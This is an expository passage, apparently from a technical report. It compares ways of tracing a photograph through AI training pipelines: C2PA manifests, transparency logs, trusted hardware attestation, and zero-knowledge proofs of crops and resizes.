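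A company can also shorten the history without stating anything false. C2PA discourages replacing old manifests but accepts that a publisher may want to remove the details of how someone took and edited a picture. IPTC goes further and recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips out every earlier manifest and signs a new one that contains only what it is willing to vouch for. This protects photographers and sources, since a picture's exact time and location can put people in danger, and many tools can't yet remove such details selectively.

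That may well be right for someone who photographs a protest. But if the agency does this, its own manifest becomes the first entry in the history, and the outsider can no longer check the camera's signature. The data company could remove the agency from the record in the same way.

### Permission to train

Manifests can also record the owner's wishes about AI. CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* covers four uses: data mining, input to a trained model, training a generative model, and training another kind of model, such as an object detector. It separates the two kinds of training because generative models, unlike object detectors, can make new pictures from what they learned.

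For each use, the owner can choose "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained" (conditions apply). The agency could let its picture be used to train an object detector, forbid generative training and ask anyone who wants to use it for data mining to contact the agency. The labels for these choices used to begin with `c2pa.` and now begin with `cawg.`. C2PA's core specification, which reached version 2.5 in October 2026, leaves such preferences to extensions.

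A manifest can record a refusal, but the Content Authenticity Initiative says manifests don't enforce permissions. A smart contract in a system like IBis, by contrast, can withhold approval if a licence has expired. With a manifest, the developer has to look for the refusal and obey it. Unless the data company repeated the refusal in its own manifest, the developer's software also has to follow the ingredients back to the original picture's manifest. The European Commission is considering the assertion for a list of agreed ways to opt out of text and data mining, and IPTC expects the final list in late 2026.

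Manifests can also help the developer filter out generated pictures. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a manifest can identify a picture as AI-generated or mark the regions that AI changed. A developer that wants only photographs could discard pictures whose manifests record either. This would miss generated pictures that have no manifest, so the developer would still need other filters.

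### Datasets and models

The same structure can also cover training data. According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a training set stored as a single file can have a single manifest. The manifest's hash shows whether anyone has tampered with the data since signing, for instance by planting examples meant to corrupt the model. If the set has many files, one top-level manifest can list them all as ingredients, and pictures among them can keep their own manifests.

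Registering the developer's million pictures as one archive would end the graph at that archive, as it would on Ethereum. Listing every picture preserves the links to the agency but makes the record much larger. If each picture's manifests took 5 kilobytes, a million pictures would need 5 gigabytes, about 150 times as much as a list of their hashes alone. That is still manageable compared with the size of the pictures themselves, and the developer pays no fee per entry.

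According to earlier C2PA guidance, existing datasets were text or binary files with no room for a manifest, so the manifest had to go in a separate file beside them. Software can now embed manifests in Parquet and JSONL files, two common dataset formats, and in model formats such as ONNX and SafeTensors.

Docs.rs' *c2pa-ml 0.2.0* documents a software library that does this for models. A SafeTensors file begins with a header that gives the position of each block of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The library puts the manifest in the header and leaves the weights untouched. The positions remain correct when the header grows because they are measured from the start of the weights, not the start of the file. Removing the manifest restores the original file exactly.

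The library only inserts and extracts manifests, so the developer needs other software to write and sign them. Lib.rs' *Atlas C2PA Library* (2025) provides tools for both, including manifest types for datasets, models and training processes. A signed model manifest could name the training set as an ingredient, and the training set's manifest could lead back to the agency. As with the blockchain registries, the developer could still leave out some of the data it used.

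### Adoption in late 2026

Makers of generative models have widely adopted C2PA. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add manifests to generated content, and Anthropic and Mistral began doing so in September and December 2026. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that can sign what they capture, and Google and other phone makers have released phones that can do the same. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. In September, blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reported that Fotoware, which makes image-management software for organisations, had added C2PA support from capture to publication.

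Fewer of these products have been through the conformance programme, which opened fully in October 2025. C2PA closed its interim trust list to new certificates at the end of that year. By mid-2026 no dedicated camera or desktop editing program had passed, although the camera app on Google's Pixel phones had. Canon relies on its own trust list, and Photoshop relies on a certificate from the interim list. Software that checks manifests may still accept interim certificates, but C2PA doesn't require it to.

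If the agency's photographer uses a Canon camera and the data company crops the picture in Photoshop, a strict checker could therefore reject both signatures. The companies could avoid this by signing through a conforming service on IPTC's list, such as a product from DigiCert or Trufo, but they would then depend on that service to describe edits made in other software.

Reading manifests is less common than writing them. TikTok, which C2PA welcomed to its steering committee in July 2026, labels an upload as AI-generated if its manifest identifies it that way. YouTube uses manifests to show that a camera recorded a video. LinkedIn displays an icon that viewers can click for details, but it shows them a copy of the picture without the manifest, so they can't check it with other software. Elsewhere, people generally need a browser extension to see manifest details. The conformance programme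 tests how particular products make and check manifests, but it doesn't oblige platforms to keep or display them.

None of the deployments that IPTC lists is at a company that prepares training data. The agency can already sign the protest picture, and the operator of a generative model can sign the model's output, but the cropping, labelling and filtering in between still mostly happen without manifests.

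## The case for trusted hardware and append-only logs

With signed manifests alone, the outsider still has to trust the data company's account of the crop, and the agency may never learn what later companies made from its picture. Some engineers think they can solve both problems without an open blockchain. Each company would record its steps in a public log that outsiders can audit, and the processor that carried out a step would sign a statement identifying the program it ran.

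### How a transparency log works

The model for such logs is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that identify websites. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces the creation of public logs to this attack. Most certificate authorities now log the certificates they issue, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without evidence of logging. A log can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the website's owner can use it to find one.

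A transparency log is a Merkle tree whose operator adds entries at one end and signs each new root. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, just as the developer could prove that the cropped picture was in its training set. A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date.

Suppose that the agency saves the root, $h_{1234}$, when the log has four entries. Once the log has seven, its root is

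$$\text{new root} = H(h_{1234},\ h_{567})$$

The operator sends the agency $h_{567}$. The agency hashes its saved root together with $h_{567}$ and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the two wouldn't match.

The proof can be longer if the number of entries in the old tree was not a power of two. Had the agency saved the root at three entries, $H(h_{12}, h_3)$, the operator would need to send $h_{12}$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{567}$. The agency would rebuild the old root from $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, and the new root from all four hashes. Because $h_{12}$ and $h_3$ go into both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both trees. Under the rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a proof for a log of 2<sup>20</sup> entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

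### Operators who keep two lists

An operator could still cheat by keeping two trees. It might show the agency a log in which the data company never handled the agency's picture, and show a regulator another in which the company registered the picture with a licence. Each tree would be append-only, so both would pass every consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

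The agency and the regulator would discover the trick if they compared roots. Researchers have proposed ways for users' software to compare roots automatically, but *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardised or deployed one for website certificates. Instead, browsers typically require each certificate to appear in two logs, which the certificate authority chooses from an approved set.

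Newer logs rely on witnesses. A witness is an independent computer that stores the last root it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof before adding its own signature, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. If the outsider accepts a root only when at least *N* out of *M* witnesses have signed it, the operator needs 2*N* signatures to get two conflicting roots accepted, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must have signed both. With a threshold of 10 out of 15, at least five witnesses must be dishonest.

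Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 such devices held by trusted custodians. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network and puts its reputation behind all of them, so they are less independent than 15 separately run devices would be. Newer logs also fix a smaller problem, which is that a browser normally receives only an operator's signed promise to log a certificate. Valsorda explains that software using the newer logs checks the inclusion proof itself.

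Monitors, not witnesses, check what the entries contain. They download new entries and search them for mistakes or fraud. In the running example, the agency would have to be a monitor or hire one, because it knows which companies have licensed its picture.

### How a processor vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that such an environment can hide a computation from the company that owns the server and sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

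The data company could crop the picture on trusted hardware. When the company starts the cropping program in the protected area, the processor hashes the program and keeps the hash, known as a measurement. The program then crops the picture and hashes both the original and the result. The processor signs the measurement and the two picture hashes with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The outsider checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the hash of a cropping program that somebody has inspected. If everything matches, and the agency signed the same hash for the original, the outsider knows without seeing the original that the small picture is a crop of the agency's picture.

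This depends on someone having read the source code and confirmed that it produces the program with that hash. An attestation is also much less useful for the label, because it can show that a particular tool saved the word "protest" but not that the employee who typed it was right.

### AMP

Microsoft's *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) was an early design that combined a log with trusted hardware. It was meant to let browsers confirm that a known publisher had released a picture or video. As with C2PA, the publisher signs a manifest that contains the file's hash and, for an edited file, points to the manifests of its sources.

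Websites often pass on files without their manifests, so AMP also has a searchable database. A browser hashes the file it receives and looks up the matching manifest. Any edit changes the hash, so each version of a video needs its own entries. England and colleagues expected publishers to release 22 billion ten-second chunks of original video a year, and estimated that an index of these originals would take 1.4 terabytes, small enough for one machine. They also assumed that distributors would make 99 variants of each video, which brings the total to 2.2 trillion chunks. At their 64 bytes per chunk, the full index would take about 140 terabytes. The operator would have to split it across machines, which England and colleagues considered easy.

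The publisher also registers the manifest on a ledger run by a consortium of named members. The members vote on who may join and on changes to the ledger's software. The ledger stores entries in a Merkle tree, periodically signs the root and gives the publisher a receipt. Anyone with the manifest, the receipt and the ledger's public key can check the registration offline.

The members' computers use a protocol called Raft to agree on the order of entries. Raft tolerates crashes but assumes that no computer sends false messages. AMP relies on trusted execution environments to make that assumption reasonable. This avoids the slower voting that permissioned blockchains use to guard against dishonest members, and three computers are enough to survive the failure of one. With seven computers in one region, the ledger handled about 30,000 entries a second, more than the 11,575 that Microsoft's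 researchers expected to need. At 30,000 a second, registering the developer's million pictures would take about 33 seconds.

However, AMP's hardware protects the ledger, not the editing. England and colleagues say that a file with a valid transformation manifest may be unrelated to its stated original, and that users must decide whether to trust whoever signed the manifest. AMP could record the data company's account of the crop quickly and permanently, but this would not make the account more believable.

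### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, describes a system that tracks a model from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, using trusted hardware at each step. A program called the attestation client runs on the machine that carries out each step. Before the step begins, the client checks the machine's hardware, firmware and software, and has a verification service check the inputs. During data processing, it records changes to the dataset and the operations that made them. During training, it records the settings and how the model's weights change.

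When the step finishes, the client hashes everything that went in and came out, and signs the whole record with a key from the trusted execution environment. This record is a transformation attestation. It includes the hash of the attestation for each input, which links the steps into a chain. In the running example, the chain would look like this:

| Step | Files hashed | Other details recorded | Earlier attestations included |
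|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and resize | Original, small picture | Cropping program and settings | None |
| Label | Small picture, labelled picture | Labelling tool | Crop and resize |
| Filter and merge | All incoming pictures, training set | Filtering program and changes to the set | Label, plus those for the other pictures |
| Train | Training set, model | Settings and changes in the weights | Filter and merge |

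If the data company swapped the picture between cropping and labelling, the hash of the labelling tool's input wouldn't match the hash of the crop's output. Leaving out a source is also harder than with a blockchain registry or a manifest, because the client hashes every file that enters the program rather than relying on the developer to list them. The developer could still mix in scraped pictures before the first attested step.

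The attestations go into a transparency log, alongside the expected hashes of approved files and programs. Each stage can have its own Merkle tree, which includes the root of the previous stage's tree. A verifier checks the signatures and the expected hashes, then the hardware's evidence about what ran, and then follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

The Atlas prototype writes its records as C2PA manifests, uses Intel's trusted execution environment and stores the results in an extended version of Rekor, a public log for software signatures. The Intel group tested it on two language models. For BERT, it tracked further training and deployment. For the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, it tracked versions built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time grew in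 proportion to model size, and storing earlier results and checking several parts at once cut it by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary. Both case studies began with finished models, so the chain didn't cover the data that originally trained them. Atlas could protect data on its way to a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the computation in training, but it had limited means of attesting what happened there. It also didn't support training spread over many machines, which is how developers build large generative models. These gaps matter less for the steps before training, because cropping and merging run well on ordinary processors and the data company can process each picture separately.

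Hardware for the GPU part already exists. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia introduced the H100 with confidential computing in 2023, and Google introduced a cloud service for confidential training on H100 clusters in May 2025.

### Standards for logs and signed models

Atlas and AMP each had their own log format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common one called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how it works. The data company signs a statement about the small picture and sends it to a log. The log's operator checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement and returns a receipt that anyone can check offline.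 The policy also has to be in the log, so auditors can see which rules applied at the time. If the statement is confidential, the company can register a hash of it instead.

Each statement names a subject. If the data company and the developer both used the agency's identifier for the picture, the agency could search the log for everything they had registered about it and follow the picture forward, which manifests don't allow. But Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a company can register false statements or withhold some of the true ones, and they advise users to reject statements without a receipt from a log they trust. Browsers enforce a similar rule for certificates. Developers could likewise refuse training data that comes without receipts, but they have little reason to unless a customer or regulator asks for receipts.

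The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the specification for how software communicates with a log was with the editors. The IETF's steering group was due to consider a receipt format for the ledger software that AMP used on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related drafts, many about recording the actions of AI agents. A few are closer to the running example and cover the release of model weights or evidence of how data was transformed before disclosure. Another draft, by Sharif, would link signed attestations from training data to a model's output. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so these drafts are only proposals.

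Companies already sign finished models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released software for signing them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it works with models of any format or size. Developers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. NVIDIA signs each model version it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

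The signature covers the hashes of all the model's files, including its weights and configuration, so a customer can tell whether anyone has altered them. It doesn't cover the training data, and details of the training are optional. Google (2025) says its assurance holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. With a signed model, the outsider could confirm which developer released it, but not whether the agency's picture was in the training set.

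### What is lost when a trusted party fails

A thief who steals a log's signing key can issue receipts for statements that the log doesn't contain. The operator then has to return to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. Auditors who kept copies of the log can confirm which entries predate the theft. Users can protect themselves by requiring receipts from several logs, as long as their software counts them correctly. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834*, a library for checking Sigstore signatures had a flaw that let one compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

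Monitors can fail without anyone attacking them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates appeared in public logs, and Cloudflare runs both its own logs and a monitor that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. But the monitor didn't send alerts for numerical addresses, and it produced so many alerts for other names that Cloudflare hadn't turned it on for all its domains. Other people noticed the certificates in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. A photo agency with millions of pictures and a few engineers could easily miss a false entry for as long.

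Kong and colleagues propose that monitors work together. In their prototype, 32 monitors jointly approve what users see, and the system still works if up to eight are corrupt. This protects against dishonest monitors and operators who keep two lists, but it wouldn't help anyone notice that a correctly logged statement about the agency's picture was false.

A failure of the hardware would do more damage, because the attestation is the only part of this system that checks the crop itself. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments. In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on those processors. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated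 its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its product's protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack in practice.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears remote attackers. It does not suit the protest picture, because the server may belong to the data company, which is the party the outsider wants to check. If the company extracted the processor's key, it could swap in a different picture and sign an attestation that an honest program had cropped the original. The log would accept the entry, and the monitors would find nothing wrong with it.

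The data company could rent a server from a cloud provider and run the crop there, so that its own staff never touch the machine. The outsider would have to trust the provider to guard its machines and not help the data company cheat. The outsider would still depend on the processor's manufacturer, which could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real processor. If the hardware fails, the log still records which company signed each statement and roughly when, so the outsider has about as much evidence as signed manifests provide. With a mathematical proof of the crop, the outsider wouldn't need to trust any processor.

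## The case for mathematical proof of each transformation

A log entry or manifest marked "cropped" is only a claim. Some cryptographers want the data company to prove the crop instead. The company would publish the cropped picture with a proof, which is a file of numbers, and anyone could run a program on the two to confirm that the picture is a crop of one the agency signed. Whoever runs it would still have to trust the agency's signature, but not the data company, and would never see the original.

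With C2PA, the reader has to trust the editing software and its signing key. Datta, Chen and Boneh object in *VerITAS* that open-source editors typically have no way to protect such a key. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues add in *ZK-IMG* (2022) that a government can force a citizen to hand over a key, whereas a camera manufacturer can destroy its copy after putting the key in the camera.

Proofs are for cases where the original has to stay private, perhaps because the agency sells it or the data company cropped out a protester's face. A regulator with the power to demand the original hardly needs a proof, because it can repeat the crop and compare the results. Checking a proof instead would save little time. Kang and colleagues found that adjusting the contrast of a high-definition picture took about 10 milliseconds, and checking a proof of the same edit took about 6.

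### What a proof has to guarantee

In the running example, the data company is the prover and the outsider is the verifier. Balan and colleagues define a zero-knowledge proof by three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The proof systems for images are sound only against provers with limited computing power, but digital signatures have the same limitation.

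The crop requires a stronger property than soundness in this sense. The statement "a picture exists that matches the signed hash and crops to this small picture" is almost certainly true of any small picture, even a forged one. The pixels outside the crop could take any values, so there are vastly more possible originals than the 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, and some of them will match the signed hash by chance, although nobody could find one. The data company therefore has to prove that it *knows* such an original. Cryptographers call this property knowledge soundness, and its formal definition requires that an algorithm could extract the original from any prover that succeeds.

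Most of the picture systems use zk-SNARKs, a family of proofs that are usually short and quick to check. They are also non-interactive, so the data company makes the proof once and the outsider can check it two years later without contacting the company.

### Proving the crop

Suppose the original is 6,632 × 4,976 pixels, about 33 megapixels, and the data company keeps a 2,048 × 1,365 rectangle. Datta and colleagues tested these sizes because they roughly match images from a Sony camera that signs its photos and pictures on *The New York Times* website.

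The public inputs are the agency's public key *vk*, the small picture *x* and the permitted operation *f*, which includes the position of the rectangle. The secret inputs are the original *w* and the agency's signature σ. The data company proves that it knows a *w* and a σ for which

$$f(w) = x \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Verify}(vk, w, \sigma) = 1$$

Its software breaks these two conditions into constraints, which are simple equations between whole numbers. If the rectangle starts *a* rows down and *b* columns across, the constraints for the crop are

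$$x_{i,j} = w_{i+a,\ j+b}$$

with one equation for each pixel and colour. That makes about 8.4 million equations, but each only says that two numbers are equal.

Shrinking the picture takes some arithmetic. If the company halves the width and height, each new value is the average of four old ones. The proof system can't round a division, so the software adds a remainder *r*:

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 4x + r, \qquad r \in \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$$

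If the old values are 100, 101, 103 and 105, their sum is 409, so *x* is 102 and *r* is 1. Without the limit on *r*, the company could set *x* to 0 and *r* to 409, turning the pixel black.

The outsider's software doesn't go through the constraints one at a time. The prover encodes all the values as polynomials and commits to them. It also turns the constraints into an equation between polynomials that holds everywhere only if every constraint holds. The verifier then tests the equation at a random point. If even one pixel is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and the chance that they happen to agree at that point is at most

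$$\frac{d}{|F|}$$

where *d* is their degree and |*F*| is the number of points to choose from. With a degree of 2<sup>30</sup> and 2<sup>256</sup> points, the chance is 2<sup>−226</sup>. To avoid a live exchange with the verifier, the prover takes the "random" point from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose a convenient one.

A dishonest company might use the agency's real picture to satisfy the signature condition and a forged one to satisfy the crop condition. Datta and colleagues prevent this by requiring both halves of the proof to use the same commitment to the original.

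The public inputs can reveal more than intended. VerITAS gives the verifier the remainders from shrinking a picture or converting it to greyscale. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, warn that the greyscale remainders could let someone reconstruct the original colours quite accurately. Their system hides the remainders and proves only that they are small.

### Why hashing costs more than cropping

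The agency signs a hash of the whole original, so the proof has to cover the hashing of all 99 million colour values, including those the company cropped out. SHA-256 is poorly suited to this because it shuffles and combines individual bits, and each of those steps becomes several equations. Cryptographers have designed hash functions for use in proofs, of which Poseidon is the best known, but even these take a lot of computation to prove.

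Kang and colleagues measured how much time and memory a proof takes with and without a Poseidon hash of the original image, using a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 512 GB of memory. Proving a crop from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 720 × 480 took 7.8 seconds and 1.7 GB without the hash, and 328 seconds (about 42 times as long) and 71 GB with it.

Datta and colleagues designed a hash that is easier to prove. For each colour, they write the original's values as a list *v* of about 30 million numbers from 0 to 255. A public table *A* of random numbers has 128 rows, each as long as *v*. Multiplying the table by the list gives 128 numbers:

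$$h = Av \bmod q$$

where *q* is a large prime. Poseidon then reduces these 4,096 bytes to 32. Almost all the work is multiplying and adding, which proof systems handle well.

If two different pictures *v* and *v′* had the same hash, then $A(v - v') = 0 \bmod q$, and the entries of $v - v'$ would all be small. Cryptographers believe that finding such a $v - v'$ is infeasible. It would be easy if the entries could be any size, so the proof must also show that each value in *v* lies between 0 and 255.

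The proof doesn't need to check all 128 rows separately. The verifier's challenge supplies a list *s* of 128 random numbers, and the prover shows that

$$s^{T}h = (s^{T}A)v$$

This combines the rows into one. If any entry of *h* is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ.

This hash is meant for cameras. A signer with more computing power can avoid the hashing proof by signing a polynomial commitment to the picture. The crop's proof already uses polynomials, so linking it to that commitment takes little extra work. The agency in the running example could do this on an ordinary server. Making the commitment took 20 seconds and 19 GB of memory in VerITAS, and 4 seconds and 10 GB in the best version of HyperVerITAS.

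Neither method helps with pictures that carry an ordinary signature over a SHA-256 hash. The agency would have to re-sign its archive, and camera makers would have to change what their cameras sign.

### From thumbnails to full-size photographs

PhotoProof, which Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer presented in 2016, showed that such proofs were possible, but it took 306 seconds to prove an edit to a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels, a 33-megapixel photograph would take a week. In 2022, ZK-IMG took under 3 seconds for a picture of the same size as PhotoProof's, on a machine with half as many processor threads.

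In 2021, Hankyung Ko and colleagues built a system that could handle larger pictures by allowing only one kind of edit, covering parts of the picture with black tiles. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report in *Eva* that this system takes about 16 microseconds per pixel and produces proofs of 223 bytes. At that speed, a picture of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels takes a little over two minutes. The agency could use the system to hide a protester's face, but the system couldn't prove that the data company had shrunk the picture correctly.

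VerITAS was the first system to prove edits to pictures as large as those from current signing cameras. Greiner and colleagues later compared their system with VIMz and TilesProof-MT, which also run on a laptop. VIMz works through a picture in small steps and merges the proofs as it goes. TilesProof-MT splits the picture into tiles, an approach that Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2024) introduced to keep the original private without needing a large machine.

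| System | Original | Machine | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | 128 × 128 | 8 processor threads | 5.1 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 2.7 KB |
| ZK-IMG, crop | 1,280 × 720 | 64 virtual processors, 512 GB | 5.5 minutes | 0.007 seconds | 3 KB |
| VerITAS, signed by a camera | About 30 megapixels | 12 cores, 131 GB | About an hour | About 2 seconds | 130–230 KB |
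| VerITAS, crop, signed by a powerful computer | 33 megapixels | 12 cores, 131 GB | 4.9 minutes | About 2 seconds | 100–200 KB |
| HyperVerITAS, crop | 33 megapixels | Laptop, 36 GB | 6.7 minutes | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT, crop | 33 megapixels | Laptop, 36 GB | 30 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 129 KB |
| VIMz, crop | 33 megapixels | Laptop, 36 GB | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

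Only the last three rows come from the same laptop and the same crop. VerITAS ran out of memory on that laptop with images larger than about 4 megapixels.

Greiner and colleagues say in their summary that HyperVerITAS beats VerITAS on all key measures, but their results don't support this for proof size. On a 4-megapixel image, the fastest version of HyperVerITAS took a tenth of the time VerITAS did but produced a proof about 157 times as large. At 33 megapixels, its proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed original image. Another version keeps proofs to about 55 KB, but it ran out of memory above 8 megapixels. VIMz is much more convenient for the outsider but much slower for the data company.

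Any of these systems would work for one disputed photograph, but the million pictures in the developer's training set would be much harder to handle. With originals of this size, HyperVerITAS would need nearly 13 years of laptop time and produce 363 terabytes of proofs. VIMz would need 213 years, although its proofs would fit in 11 gigabytes. Datta and colleagues estimated a cloud cost of at most 9 cents per edit when the signer has made a polynomial commitment, or about $90,000 for one edit to each of the million pictures. Registering one step for each picture on Ethereum would cost slightly more, $105,000 at December's ether price. With camera signatures, the cost of proof rises to about $2.42 a picture, or $2.4 million for the million.

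### Video

A minute of high-definition video at 30 frames a second contains about 1.7 billion pixels. The video also reaches viewers in a compressed format that discards detail, so a proof about the edited frames wouldn't match the file they download.

Zhang and colleagues solved both problems in Eva. Video compression works on small blocks of pixels and treats them in much the same way. The prover can therefore prove a few blocks at a time and merge each result into a running proof, a technique called folding. This keeps the memory needed for the main stage at about 10 GB, however long the video is. The verifier can also recover some of the compressor's intermediate results from the compressed file, so the proof can leave out the hardest parts of the compression.

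Eva took about 2.5 hours to prove the editing and compression of a one-minute video on a desktop computer. A later version took about 2.4 hours for a two-minute video, which is still 72 times the video's length. The final proof is only 448 bytes. Eva's constraints describe blocks of pixels, so a soundtrack would need separate constraints.

In August 2026, Frolov, Guo and colleagues proposed a different design in *zk-Cinema*. It represents common edits as matrix multiplications and stores the video in a form that suits the proof system. It can handle larger videos by using fast storage and many processors at once. The researchers describe its speed as competitive with earlier systems, so it still appears to need hours of computing.

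### Several edits and several companies

If the data company both crops a picture and turns it grey, HyperVerITAS can cover the two edits with one proof. It treats each edit as a matrix multiplication plus a correction, and two of these in a row make another of the same kind:

$$A_2(A_1 w + e_1) + e_2 = (A_2 A_1)w + (A_2 e_1 + e_2)$$

If the data company does the crop and the developer does the grey conversion, each has to prove its own step, because the developer doesn't have the original. ZK-IMG links such proofs through hashes. The data company proves that a picture with hash $H_2$ is a crop of the signed original, whose hash is $H_1$. The developer proves that its grey picture is a grey conversion of a picture with hash $H_2$. An outsider checks both proofs and confirms that $H_2$ is the same in each, so the cropped colour picture can also stay private. Each link requires more hashing,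 and the proving time rose from 328 to 557 seconds when ZK-IMG hashed the output of the crop as well as the input.

These proofs don't need a blockchain, because anyone with the cropped picture, the proof and the agency's public key can check the crop offline. Publishing the proof on a blockchain also records when it was published. Kang and colleagues give the example of the photograph of President Obama watching the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The White House could have published a hash and a proof of the edit immediately, and later shown that the picture existed before its release.

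A blockchain can do more if it checks the proofs itself. If the Ethereum contract that Lüthi and colleagues designed required a proof of each crop, the data company could no longer list a licensed picture as the parent of a scraped one, though it could still list the scraped picture without a parent.

*Towards Trustless Provenance* (Mikołajczyk, Hassanizadeh and Ebrahimi, 2025) extends VIMz into a system for verifying and trading media on a blockchain. Succinct's *Tales from the Hacker House* describes a smaller prototype, an image editor with a smart contract that verifies each edit and stores the image's full lineage. The prototype generates its proofs on Succinct's network of computers. Whoever computes a proof needs its secret inputs, so those computers could see the original image unless the system has further safeguards.

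Eva's 448-byte proof is small enough for a blockchain's validators to check, but a 363 MB proof would have to be kept off the chain.

### Proofs about hidden details

Proofs can also cover the information attached to a picture. The agency may want to show roughly where its photographer stood without giving the exact location. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes how to replace the location in a C2PA manifest with a proof that it lies within a chosen distance of a public landmark. The agency could prove that the manifest placed the camera within a kilometre of the city hall. Such a proof takes seconds to make and milliseconds to check.

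Proving each transformation preserves more evidence than the clean-slate stamping that IPTC recommends. But the proof concerns the location recorded in the manifest, which is wrong if someone gave the camera a false location.

### Croppable signatures

If cropping is the only edit, a special kind of signature can replace these proofs. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, December 2025) describes one for JPEG, the most common format for photographs.

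The agency's software divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the same size that JPEG uses. It creates a temporary private key *k* for this picture alone and signs each block together with its position:

$$S_{ij} = k \cdot H(i \mid j \mid x_{ij})$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the block in row *i* and column *j*, and *H* is a hash function that outputs points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together. The agency then uses its permanent key to sign the matching temporary public key and the picture's width and height.

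To crop the picture, the data company discards the unwanted blocks and adds up the signatures of the rest:

$$S'' = \sum S_{ij}$$

The sum is a single point, so the signature on the cropped picture is the same size whether it covers ten blocks or ten thousand. The outsider checks the sum against the remaining blocks and the temporary public key. The data company needs no key of its own. It can't move a block, because each signature includes the block's position, and it can't insert one from another picture, because that picture has a different temporary key.

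The agency does have to send a large signature with the original. A 1,024 × 768 picture contains 12,288 blocks, each with its own signature. Larger blocks reduce this number but make crops less precise, because the company can crop only along block edges. The prototype also uses short keys with 80-bit security, which an attacker could break in roughly 2<sup>80</sup> operations. ZK-IMG's hash function is set for 128 bits.

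Perazzo and colleagues say that zk-SNARK proofs are larger and slower to check than croppable signatures. This is true of some systems in the table above, but ZK-IMG's proofs take up a few kilobytes and can be checked in milliseconds, and the tests of croppable signatures measured only file sizes, not checking time. Croppable signatures have a clearer advantage for the data company, which adds up some signatures instead of spending minutes or hours computing a proof.

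However, the data company in the running example also shrinks the picture, which invalidates the signature. The agency can't sign every possible size in advance. The company could provide a croppable signature for the full-size crop and a zero-knowledge proof for the shrinking, so that it at least wouldn't have to prove anything about the pixels it cropped out. Nobody appears to have built this combination.

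### What the proof doesn't settle

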